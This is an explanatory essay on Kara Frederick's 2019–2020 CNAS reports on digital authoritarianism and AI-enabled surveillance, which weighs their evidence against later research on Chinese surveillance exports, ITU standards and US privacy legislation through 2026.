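# Kara Frederick's CNAS reports on digital authoritarianism and surveillance technology

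## What did Frederick write at CNAS, and what problem was she addressing?

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy analyst. In 2019 and 2020, as a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, she wrote a series of texts about how authoritarian governments use and export digital surveillance, and how democracies should respond. The two main ones are the CNAS reports *The Razor's Edge* (3 September 2020) and *Democracy by Design* (15 December 2020).

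The problem Frederick (2020) describes in *Democracy by Design* is that democracies did not yet have a model for confronting authoritarian uses of the internet and social media. Many people, she writes, had expected these technologies to spread control of information more widely and make societies more open. Authoritarian governments instead used them to keep order at home, collect data, make money and gain influence abroad, and other countries began to copy China's methods.

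### CNAS and the Digital Freedom Initiative

CNAS describes itself as an independent, bipartisan research institution that works on national security and defence policy. On 25 February 2019, it and the Quadrivium Foundation launched a two-year project, Countering High-Tech Illiberalism, with a CNAS press release of the same name. A grant from Quadrivium, which Kathryn and James Murdoch had founded in 2013, supported the work. Both partners feared that authoritarian states with advanced technology would tighten control at home and spread their practices abroad. CNAS also worried that such states might outperform liberal societies in some parts of the economy and so weaken the case for political freedom.

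CNAS's project page, *Countering High-Tech Illiberalism*, lists six lines of work, including studies of China's digital infrastructure, financial technology and illiberal populism. Frederick's reports belong to the Digital Freedom Initiative, directed by Paul Scharre, the head of the centre's technology programme. According to CNAS, the initiative aimed to find ways to protect "digital democracy" in the United States and abroad by preserving the value of digital technologies for free citizens and helping to defeat the abuse of those technologies.

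The Initiative drew on a consultative group, the Digital Freedom Forum, which CNAS launched on 20 November 2019 (CNAS, 2019). Its three co-chairs were Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security; Kelly Ayotte, a former senator; and Nicole Wong, a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration who had earlier worked at Google and Twitter. Scharre was executive director and Frederick research director. The members came from universities, think tanks, technology firms and civil-liberties groups, and included James Murdoch. A later membership list, CNAS's *Digital Freedom Forum*, also includes Facebook's vice president for US public policy and a China researcher from Human Rights Watch. Frederick states in the December report that its views are hers alone, not the Forum's.

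She came to the subject from counterterrorism. She spent six years as an analyst at the Department of Defense and later helped create and lead Facebook's counterterrorism analysis programme. In April 2021 the Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, announced that it had hired her for its technology policy centre. She worked there from May 2021 to January 2025, according to ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*. The Trump administration then picked her as senior policy adviser to the White House deputy chief of staff.

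### The texts in order

Frederick wrote the first text with Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, for *The Wall Street Journal* of 15 March 2019. *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* describes how Chinese authorities search large data sets for "abnormal" behaviour among Muslims in Xinjiang, and how Moscow has some 5,000 cameras with facial recognition. Frederick and Fontaine expected artificial intelligence to let governments tailor propaganda to each person. They also expected the tools to go on sale soon, so that even "second-tier tyrannies" could use them.

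On 1 October 2019, Frederick submitted her next paper, *Reclaiming Cyber Governance as a Bulwark Against—and Not a Tool of—Illiberalism*, to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study US cyber policy. When she testified in the Senate a month later, she still called the paper unpublished, but she acknowledged in footnotes that her testimony borrowed from it. One borrowed passage concerns new Chinese rules that would open the data on any network in China to state inspection.

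Frederick (2019) testified on 5 November before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and terrorism, at the hearing *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed to Criminals, China*. She focused on what happens to Americans' data. Her main example was TikTok, whose owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. Chinese law requires companies there to cooperate with state intelligence work. Her first recommendation was that federal agencies jointly review imports of communications technology and keep untrusted suppliers from collecting American data.

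*The Razor's Edge*, published the following September, widened the scope to the whole world. Frederick sorts countries into authoritarian regimes, democracies and "global swing states", her term for countries such as India, Brazil, Turkey, Indonesia and the Philippines that combine democratic and illiberal ways of governing. She compares how each group used surveillance before the COVID-19 pandemic and in its first months, when governments were rushing out contact-tracing apps. She worried that governments would keep their emergency powers after the pandemic ended. She treats cameras and other sensors, networks and data processing as parts of one surveillance ecosystem, along with the companies, markets and laws that shape their use.

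In *Democracy by Design*, Frederick asks how American technology companies, with their government's help, should respond when authoritarian governments abroad use technology illiberally. She recommends that Washington help firms judge the risks of working under such governments and penalize those who take part in abuses. But she argues that a purely defensive strategy will fail in the long run, so the longest part of the report sets out a positive programme of privacy protection, cooperation among allies and commercial norms.

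Frederick's focus shifted from foreign suppliers' access to American data to what American companies do abroad. The shift is easiest to see in a list of warning signs that she used three times. The list includes data collection for political or social control, a record of selling surveillance systems to abusive governments, and the lack of independent courts and a free press. In the Senate, Frederick wanted officials to use these signs to decide which foreign suppliers to keep away from American data. Ten months later she put them into a scorecard that would warn American companies about foreign governments. In December she proposed adding a shorter version to the State Department's annual human rights reports.

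This was a shift in emphasis, and the earlier texts already contained parts of the later ones. The March 2019 essay was about the export of surveillance well before *The Razor's Edge*, and Frederick had already urged American companies in her testimony to adopt rules for dealing with authoritarian regimes. Her focus was narrower that autumn probably largely because of the Senate hearing's subject, which the organisers chose.

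### Digital authoritarianism and high-tech illiberalism

Two terms recur in the project. *Digital authoritarianism* is the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to monitor, censor and control people, at home or abroad. At the Forum's launch, Johnson called digital authoritarianism a real threat to democracies everywhere. *High-tech illiberalism* is CNAS's broader term for uses of technology that curtail individual liberty, whoever is responsible. Frederick does not define it formally but lists its challenges: platforms that gather large amounts of data and answer to authoritarian governments, intrusive surveillance technology, human rights abuses that technology makes possible, control of information, and weak data security and privacy on global platforms.

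The last item on that list does not require a dictator, so the broader term "high-tech illiberalism" lets Frederick criticise her own country as well. "Digital authoritarianism" alone would have largely limited the reports to criticising China, Russia and their customers. American companies and universities, she writes, have contributed to repression abroad by supplying equipment, software, expertise and training data. At home, she objects to advertising technology, unaccountable algorithms, poorly secured facial recognition databases and "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from personal data.

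*The Razor's Edge* reports that the United States had one surveillance camera for every 4.6 people, close to China's one for every 4.1. It also reports that the FBI had searched driver's licence and visa photographs for more than a decade, that Baltimore had announced a trial in which three aircraft flying at once would film about 90 per cent of the city, and that London's Metropolitan Police had said it would use live facial recognition to look for suspects. The camera figures are less alarming than they look, since they do not show who owns the cameras or who can combine the footage. Frederick makes a similar point about China, where most cameras had no facial recognition.

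Even when democracies and authoritarian states use the same equipment, Frederick sees a difference in how each society decides what surveillance to allow. In a democracy, courts, legislators, journalists and campaigners can contest a system and sometimes stop it. San Francisco, Oakland and three places in Massachusetts had banned their own police and officials from using facial recognition. Israel's Supreme Court had blocked the internal security service from tracking the location of COVID-19 patients until parliament passed a law to protect privacy.

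These cases prove that correction is possible, but they don't show how often it happens. Some of Frederick's other examples are less comforting. The city bans applied only to local police and municipal staff, so they did not stop the FBI's photograph searches. Her argument therefore depends on how well democratic checks work in practice, which neither report measures. The December report is also unbalanced, because Frederick names the domestic problems in the introduction but frames her main question around authoritarian actors abroad. Her criticism of democracies leads to a remedy mainly in her proposals for a US privacy law.

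### What "liberalizing" surveillance means

The subtitle of *The Razor's Edge* is "Liberalizing the Digital Surveillance Ecosystem". Frederick uses "liberalizing" to mean bringing surveillance into line with liberal principles, which requires more restrictions than the United States had in 2020. This is close to the opposite of the word's meaning in economics, where liberalizing a market usually means removing restrictions from it.

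Frederick does not want to abolish surveillance technology, and she considers public safety, health, counterterrorism and convenience legitimate reasons to use it. Her examples include facial recognition that spots stalkers at concerts, drones that help after disasters, and software that identifies a gunman after a shooting, as happened in 2018 after the attack on the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland. She also suggests that contact-tracing apps could steer vulnerable people away from COVID-19 hotspots. The more minor benefits she lists are shorter queues at amusement parks, less crowded roads and advertisements that suit the customer. She does not assess how well each system works or how often it makes mistakes, although elsewhere in the report she notes that facial recognition has repeatedly misidentified members of minorities.

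Frederick proposes legal limits that would require the government to tell the public how it uses personal information, delete data after a fixed time, and give extra protection to biometric data (measurements of bodily features such as faces, voices and fingerprints). She also says engineers should build privacy protections into their products from the start. She even recommends that the United States export "democratic models of surveillance technology" as an alternative to China's. Most firmly, she concludes that democracies must resist the impulse to build permanent surveillance infrastructure.

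The reports are less clear about where legitimate surveillance ends. In both, Frederick says that the State Department should define "abuse" of technology. The warning signs she offers in the meantime describe a country's political system at least as much as any particular use of a camera or database, so a citywide aerial surveillance programme in an American city would match few of them. She does not propose banning any surveillance technology, though she cites city bans on facial recognition as a sign of healthy debate. The reports describe the democratic process, but they do not support the view that facial recognition in public places is wrong whatever the rules.

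### Sources and methods

Frederick worked from published material for both reports and collected no new data. *The Razor's Edge* has 123 endnotes and *Democracy by Design* has 43. Much of the material is press reporting, above all from *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. She also used investigations by non-governmental organisations, figures from think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, market forecasts, and conversations with experts between late 2019 and autumn 2020.

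The quality of this material varies. Some of it is first-hand technical research. Human Rights Watch had taken apart a police app from Xinjiang to learn what it collected, and Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, had analysed how the Chinese app WeChat filters images. But the statement that Chinese police eventually aim to link all online and offline behaviour rests on a tweet by Paul Mozur, a *New York Times* reporter who knew the subject well, and readers can check little from a tweet.

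Frederick's second-hand sourcing leads to small discrepancies. She told the Senat that about 1 million Uighurs were in detention camps in Xinjiang. Ten months later, *The Razor's Edge* gives the figure as about 1.5 million, without explaining whether the number of detainees or only the estimate had risen. She also credits a German researcher with an experiment in which 14 phone apps sent out data 7,305 times in a day, but the tweet cited in her endnote credits a German newspaper. Neither slip damages her argument, but anyone reusing a figure should check the original source.

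The circle of experts was also fairly small. Scharre ran the Initiative, reviewed both reports and appears in the endnotes as a source. Both reports cite the political scientist Sheena Greitens's work on the export of Chinese policing technology, and Greitens joined the Forum and commented on the December draft. Several of the December proposals on export controls and universities come from earlier CNAS work. This is ordinary practice at a think tank, and Frederick discloses it, but agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

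The State Department, Facebook and Google also gave feedback on *Democracy by Design*, and Frederick thanks them for it. All three had an interest in the result, because the State Department would have to carry out many of the recommendations and the two companies, one of which had employed Frederick, ran platforms of the kind she was writing about. She does not say what they suggested or what she changed. The text does not clearly favour the companies. She wants to make human rights checks on surveillance exports legally binding, where the State Department's guidance was voluntary, but she asks companies only to "consider" publishing voluntary reports on the data they collect.

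## How do the reports say AI surveillance spreads, and does the evidence agree?

In the CNAS report *The Razor's Edge*, Frederick argues that surveillance is becoming cheaper and more powerful because several technologies are improving together, and that China exports the resulting systems along with standards and laws that suit them. Other research supports much of this but gives buyers a larger role.

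### Sensors, networks and processing

In Frederick's model, surveillance has three steps. Sensors such as cameras, phones and number-plate readers collect data. Networks carry the data to where someone can use it. Processing then extracts useful information, for example by matching a face to an identity photograph or finding a pattern in a person's movements.

Progress at one step makes the others more valuable. A city gets little from thousands of high-definition cameras if its network cannot carry the video, and 5G removes that limit. The extra video would overwhelm the officers watching it, so the police need software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance* (2021), people view only 2 per cent of CCTV footage, while AI can monitor hundreds of video streams at once and send an alert when someone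 behaves unusually. Better software makes it worth installing more cameras. Frederick concludes that surveillance will need fewer staff, cost less and be everywhere.

Frederick gives no prices, but Steven Feldstein, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment, also links the spread of these systems to cheaper components in his 2022 paper, *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), he points out that automating surveillance also helps rulers politically, because they depend less on security forces that might otherwise seize power.

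### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, combines all three steps. Frederick lists some of the sensors in the region: number-plate readers at petrol stations, checkpoints with facial recognition, and "data doors" that collect information from the SIM cards of people who walk through them. Officials also take voice samples and 360-degree photographs of some residents. The platform adds more ordinary records, and Human Rights Watch's *China's Big Brother App* (2019) lists blood type, height, electricity use and parcel deliveries among them. Software searches the data and alerts officials to people it classes as suspicious. The authorities send some of these people to political education camps. Residents risked detention for things that Chinese law allows, such as buying a new SIM card or growing a beard.

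These details come from a police app that Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered between January 2018 and February 2019. *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019) explains that officials used the app to connect to the platform and that it was publicly available at the time. The app is strong evidence of what the designers wanted to collect and whom they wanted to find, but weaker evidence of how accurately the system worked in practice.

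Frederick presents Chinese surveillance as incomplete. Local governments bought systems from different companies, and the databases are often incompatible. Chinese phone companies do not share location data with local police for mass surveillance, so the police build their own trackers and end up with duplicate databases that can contradict each other. Poorer people are harder to follow because they less often use services tied to an identity, such as high-speed trains. Frederick also notes that most cameras have no facial recognition.

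Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Getting Ahead of Digital Repression*, a summary of an April 2024 expert workshop, describes similar limits. Officials still could not always use what they collected, and there were reports of extreme strain on personnel even in Xinjiang. This fits poorly with the idea that better technology needs fewer people, because even when software watches the video, someone has to follow up the alerts.

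Frederick argues that the gaps may not matter much for deterrence. People do not know which cameras recognise faces or which databases the police have linked, so they have to act as if they could be watched at any time. Feldstein makes the same argument about software that might be reading a person's messages. The argument is plausible, but neither author measures whether people changed their behaviour. If it is right, governments can also gain by bluffing. The Stanford summary suggests that Iran's talk of using facial recognition to enforce its hijab laws may be partly "security theater".

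### Exports of equipment

According to Frederick, China spreads its methods by selling equipment, promoting its technical standards and setting an example with its laws. In one of her examples of equipment, the Chinese company CloudWalk sold Zimbabwe's government a facial recognition system in 2018 and gained access to part of the country's biometric data. In another, Huawei and a Chinese state company built most of Ecuador's surveillance system, ECU-911, starting in 2011. She also cites Belgrade's plan to install 1,000 Huawei cameras at 800 locations. Frederick says that government support lets firms like Huawei undercut their competitors, and that the prospect of collecting local data gives them another reason to do so.

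Frederick writes that Chinese companies supply AI surveillance technology to more than 60 countries, including 36 in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. These figures come from Feldstein's 2019 index. For the index, one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019, on 176 countries. They looked for three uses of AI: city-wide platforms with a public security function, facial recognition, and "smart policing", which includes software that analyses data to predict crime. At least 75 countries used one or more of these. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50.

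*The Razor's Edge* uses only this index's findings on Chinese technology. Feldstein also found technology from American companies in 32 countries, including IBM in 11, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. The largest supplier outside China was NEC of Japan, which supplied 14 countries. Repressive governments rarely relied on a single source. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build "safe cities", the British company BAE had sold mass surveillance systems, and NEC was selling facial recognition cameras. The link with the Belt and Road Initiative is also weaker than Frederick's sentence might suggest, because 27 of the 63 countries with Chinese technology had not joined it.

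The index shows where the technology is, but not how much repression results from it. A country counts the same whether it has one pilot project or a national network, and Feldstein did not try to separate lawful from unlawful uses. The index therefore treats France and Uganda alike. In France, the city of Marseille worked with the Chinese company ZTE on a network of nearly 1,000 cameras. In Uganda, *The Wall Street Journal* found that Huawei technicians had helped officials spy on political opponents.

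Even the count of countries is uncertain. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, argues in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the technology was already far more widely available than Carnegie's index shows, and that the index underestimates the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. Feldstein's evidence of rapid growth is that the think tank Freedom House found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and a year later he found it in 47 of the same 65. Because different teams did the two counts, some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

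### Standards and laws

A technical standard describes how products from different makers can work together. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) compares it to the rules for encoding an MP3 file, which do not determine what music the file may contain. A surveillance standard likewise does not oblige anyone to spy, but it gives a head start to companies whose products already fit it, and a poor country that has built its infrastructure around one standard will find it hard to switch. Frederick told Axios that China's rush to establish its standards keeps others out, which holds back innovation.

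In *The Razor's Edge*, Frederick claims, citing a December 2019 *Financial Times* article, that China had submitted every surveillance standard put to the United Nations in the previous three years. The UN body in question is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and a later count of proposals there is consistent with her claim. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) identified 33 proposals with "surveillance" in their titles on the ITU's agenda in the study period that began in 2017. Editors from Chinese companies, universities and other organisations led the work on them.

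By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15 of the 33 proposed standards, dropped two and was still studying the other 16. One of the two, dropped in April 2021, was China Telecom's 2019 proposal on facial recognition, whose suggested uses included searching for suspects, checking hotel guests and tracking people who often appeared at the same places in a shopping centre. Critics, many of them European, had said that it threatened human rights and went beyond technical matters into policy. Their victory was limited, because in 2019 the ITU had already approved a standard that describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, build or the colour of their clothes.

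China's position at the ITU is also a poor guide to its position in other standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee whose biometrics group alone had adopted more than 100 standards, and China ran none of that committee's secretariats. Across 100 ISO committees on digital subjects, China ran 7 per cent of the secretariats and the United States ran 24 per cent. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, though wary of China's role there, acknowledges that ITU standards carry great weight but are not binding.

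Frederick's main legal example is a cybersecurity law that Vietnamese officials put forward in June 2018. It required service providers to give the authorities user data without a court order, and to open an office in Vietnam if the Ministry of Public Security asked for one. She sees similar laws in Uganda and Tanzania, and a similarly broad data provision in Singapore's law on "fake news". These laws do resemble Chinese law, but she gives little evidence of copying. Vietnam is a one-party state with its own reasons for wanting this data, and governments with similar aims can write similar laws independently. The case for Chinese influence is therefore weaker for laws than for equipment.

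### Three groups of countries

Frederick expects a country's political system to shape what it does with the technology. Of her three groups, she thinks the global swing states will be key to how the world adopts surveillance, and in 2020 she found their choices worrying. Brazilian officials had visited China in 2019 to learn about its methods, and a politician then proposed facial recognition cameras in all public spaces. President Jair Bolsonaro had also signed decrees to create a central database of citizens' personal and biometric data. The group's boundaries are not very clear, since Frederick defines swing states as non-Western but discusses Hungary among them.

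Frederick's claim that democracies differ in process, rather than in how much they watch, relies partly on the similar camera ratios for the United States and China. But the Chinese ratio, one camera for every 4.1 people, doesn't match another figure in the same report of about 200 million cameras for 1.34 billion people, or one for every 6.7. Her point still holds, because the United States has a great many cameras whichever figure for China is right.

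Feldstein's index supports Frederick more firmly. AI surveillance was in use in 51 per cent of advanced democracies but only 37 per cent of closed autocracies, and he concludes that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption. Military spending was a better predictor. Of the 50 biggest military spenders, 40 had the technology, probably because such countries tend to have more money, more technical skill and particular threats in mind. He also judges that autocratic governments are more prone to abuse it, but the index does not measure abuse, so that judgement has to rest on individual cases.

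### Why governments buy

Frederick mostly explains the spread from the seller's side, through subsidies, strategy and the pursuit of data. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, also looks at the buyers. Her team searched corporate, government and media reports in four languages for Chinese policing platforms, which bring data from cameras, criminal records and other sources into a command centre. They did not count countries that had only bought some Hikvision cameras, but still found these platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Huawei claimed that its own safe-city products were in more than 100 countries, but it had an incentive to exaggerate.

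Greitens found that countries were more likely to adopt a platform if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. Their level of democracy made relatively little difference. Local officials, who often make the decision, tend to be more concerned with crime than with competition between China and the United States. Similarly, an interior ministry official in Thailand told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that Thais had to ask for it.

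The Philippines shows both demand from buyers and support from the Chinese state. In November 2018, during a visit by Xi Jinping (which *The Razor's Edge* places in 2019), the government agreed to buy a system of 12,000 cameras from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. It wanted to cut crime by 15 per cent and improve response times by 25 per cent. A loan from China Eximbank, a state-owned bank, covered 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos. Philippine legislators objected to the risks for privacy and security, and the interior secretary promised that only Filipinos would handle the data. The International Republican Institute's *PRC Export of Surveillance and Security Technologies* (2024), which has case studies of Ecuador, Malaysia and Kyrgyzstan, likewise attributes the spread to the commercial skill of Chinese companies and strong direction from the state.

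A government that wants to reduce crime may still misuse the surveillance technology it buys. Greitens notes that a system can improve public safety in general and also help the authorities target the opposition. Companies cite Ecuador as a success in reducing crime, while critics list it as a case of political surveillance. When she wrote, there was almost no rigorous evidence on what these platforms did outside China, so she considered it an open question whether China was "exporting digital authoritarianism".

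The most systematic evidence since then is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), in which the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues studied international deals in facial recognition and related surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index, of which only 313 described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies involved, and of 2,878 surveillance firms in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals against 215 for the United States, but it accounted for only about 15 per cent of the total.

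Two countries may trade a lot of surveillance AI simply because they trade a lot of technology, so the economists compared this trade with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. China still stood out as an exporter of surveillance AI. These exports also went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. The economists found no such political bias in American exports of surveillance AI or in China's exports of other advanced products.

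The averages reconcile this with the findings of Feldstein and Greitens. Strong democracies averaged about 18 import deals from all countries, of which 1.6, or about 9 per cent, were with China. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged about 8.5, of which 2.2, or about 26 per cent, were with China. Regime type is a poor predictor of whether a country will buy surveillance AI, but a better one of whether it will buy from China.

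The study also suggests that some governments buy surveillance AI to control unrest as well as crime. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China in years of political unrest. Their imports had not been rising beforehand, and the pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in other advanced products. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. Political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time, but this does not prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down may buy surveillance equipment and weaken the courts as parts of the same effort.

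The data come largely from company announcements, and American firms may be less likely to announce sales to autocracies. The economists repeated their comparisons without the United States and got very similar results. Some of the buyers were private companies, and the main analysis considers only whether two countries traded at all, not how large or intrusive each system was. Although the paper is from 2025, its data end in 2021, so it cannot show whether the pattern continued after the pandemic.

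### Pandemic apps and language models

Frederick's clearest prediction was about the pandemic. She wrote that China was using it to expand surveillance and make the expansion permanent. Her main example was the Alipay Health Code, an app that gave each user a green, yellow or red code without explaining why. A red code meant two weeks of quarantine. In May 2020, health officials in Hangzhou proposed keeping the system and adding scores for habits such as smoking and drinking. She was also concerned about India, where government workers had to install the officially voluntary contact-tracing app Aarogya Setu.

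Neither app became permanent in the form she feared. China's health codes lasted almost three years. The government shut down the national travel-tracking app in December 2022 as it abandoned its zero-COVID policy, and the codes stopped controlling everyday movement. India's government told parliament in early 2023 that it had ended contact tracing through Aarogya Setu and deleted the data, though the app continued as a general health service. But Frederick was right about the danger of abuse. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. The authorities later punished five officials.

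Frederick wrote before large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were in wide use. These models could ease one of the bottlenecks she described, because they can read and summarise text that would otherwise need human analysts. The experts at the 2024 Stanford workshop thought that recent AI had made censorship less laborious, especially of video, but were uncertain about its overall effect on authoritarian systems. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uighurs. The request is evidence that someone wanted to build such a system, but not that it existed or worked.

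## Can privacy law and privacy-preserving technology offer a democratic alternative?

Frederick argues that democracies cannot credibly oppose abusive surveillance abroad while they have few limits on it at home. In her view, a US privacy law would set those limits and give other countries a model. Products with privacy built in would then spread the same principles to buyers abroad who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. In *Democracy by Design*, Frederick calls American leadership on privacy the "linchpin" of the whole agenda.

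### The legal proposals

Frederick wanted Congress to regulate both companies and the federal government, and she proposed limits on how long personal data could be kept. She had already suggested such limits to senators in *Questions for the Record* (Frederick, 2019), for whatever companies collect beyond basic subscriber data. She wanted these protections to stay in place or become stricter if a company entered a joint venture with a Chinese firm.

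Biometric data would count as "sensitive data". Organisations would need consent before collecting or processing it, and the law would limit what they could do with it, especially in facial recognition. Frederick also wanted "limited interoperability", meaning that systems holding biometric data could not freely exchange it. Incompatible databases had hampered the police in China, and her proposal would keep that obstacle in place on purpose. (She also asks companies to invest in "interoperable privacy", which sounds like the opposite but means privacy practices that fit the rules of allied countries.)

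The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the law and offer redress to people who complained. The law would also pre-empt state privacy laws, so companies would face one national standard. For the government's own systems, Frederick proposed technical guidelines and inspections.

Consent and FTC enforcement work better for regulating companies than for regulating the state. A bank can ask customers before it records their voices, but police cannot ask everyone in a crowd before filming it, and Frederick does not say when police could act without consent. The FTC regulates businesses and has no authority over the FBI or a city police force. The inspections would have to cover government surveillance instead, and the CNAS report *The Razor's Edge* assigns them to "agreed-upon parties".

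A privacy law alone would probably not give other countries the right model either. Many were already copying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Brazil and India, two of Frederick's swing states, have since passed privacy laws, but Brazil's does not cover public security or criminal investigation, and India's lets the central government exempt its own agencies. Even China passed a personal information law in 2021 that classes biometric data as sensitive and normally requires separate consent to process it. Much of Frederick's list can therefore become law in a surveillance state, but China has no court or regulator that can enforce such rules against the police.

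### The federal privacy bills

Congress has not passed the law Frederick wanted. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee in 2022 but never reached a floor vote. In April 2024 the chairs of the responsible House and Senate committees, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes it as a comprehensive framework for consumer privacy. Its main principle was data minimisation, under which a company could collect and use only the data it needed to provide a service or for another permitted purpose.

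Frederick, by then at the Heritage Foundation, testified on the draft before a House subcommittee on 17 April 2024. She still wanted a "national data protection framework" (Heritage Foundation, *Heritage Expert Testifies Before House Committee Regarding Data Privacy*, 2024). She told members that requiring privacy by design would help regulation keep up with technology (Tiber Creek Group, *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights*, 2024).

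Her reasons had changed more than her proposals. In 2020 she had treated American technology companies mainly as partners in a contest with authoritarian states, but by 2024 she presented them as a threat to children and to Americans' rights. When a member asked who posed the greatest danger to personal data, she named TikTok and the big technology companies, according to SIFMA's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024), a trade association's summary of the hearing.

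She had also become tougher on enforcement. The 2020 report relied on the FTC, but in 2024 she said it was critical to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue companies. This put her at odds with Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, who had ruled out any bill that "empowers trial lawyers".

*Democracy by Design* (2020) called for rules on how "the federal government and commercial entities" handle data. Two months after the hearing, the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Experts Applaud American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) repeated this aim in almost the same words but left out the federal government, referring only to "entities". The bill exempted government bodies. The statement argued that if companies held less data, they would have less to use against citizens in collusion with the government. That is a benefit, but it does not limit what an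 agency collects with its own cameras.

The bill failed anyway. House leaders refused to hold a floor vote without significant changes, and the committee cancelled the session where it was due to amend and approve the text, according to Townhall's *Federal privacy law should empower main street not trial lawyers* (2024).

The current proposal is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that had a House hearing on 3 June 2026. It would replace 22 state laws with one standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, defended it by saying the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. Frederick had wanted strong privacy rules to compete with China. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, disputes that the bill would protect Americans' data and wants strict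 data minimisation and robust enforcement instead.

The bill follows Frederick's plan most closely on pre-emption, which could weaken privacy. Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that the bill would stop the state from passing stronger laws as new risks appear, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). State laws can restrain surveillance companies. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans, and lets people sue. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to sue Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs. *The Razor's Edge* cites the lawsuit as an example of democratic correction. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the country, though it could still sell to federal agencies.

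Quinlan (2026) reported in September, in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that experts thought a federal privacy law was highly unlikely to pass in 2026. States have continued to legislate, so Americans' privacy protection depends on where they live.

### Surveillance by the federal government

Federal agencies have expanded their use of facial recognition since Frederick wrote. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used the technology. In a 2023 report on seven of these agencies, the office found that staff had run about 60,000 searches before their agencies required any training in facial recognition.

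Two newer programmes conflict with Frederick's proposals. Under a rule in force since December 2025, border officials may photograph all non-citizens when they enter and leave the country, and the government can keep the pictures for up to 75 years. Immigration officers also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photograph taken in the street. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. According to an internal document that the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. These terms are hard to reconcile with Frederick's proposals for short retention and consent. The app also conflicts with her proposal for limited interoperability, because it searches photographs that the government gathered for border control.

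This weakens the first step of Frederick's argument. American courts, journalists and legislators can still challenge these programmes, which is the difference in process that she emphasises. But a diplomat who asked Brazil or Indonesia to adopt her standards in 2026 would be asking them to follow rules that the United States does not follow.

### Can companies refuse?

Frederick also thought that American companies could act as a check on their own government. In her 2019 answers to senators, she contrasted China with Apple's dispute with the FBI. She wrote that in that dispute a private company had resisted a government request and a court order "through an appeal".

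In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, and Apple asked the court to withdraw the order. The government dropped the case because it had found another way into the phone. Apple could refuse, argue its position in public and stay in business, which a Chinese company probably could not have done. But no higher court decided whether Apple had the right to refuse.

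Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

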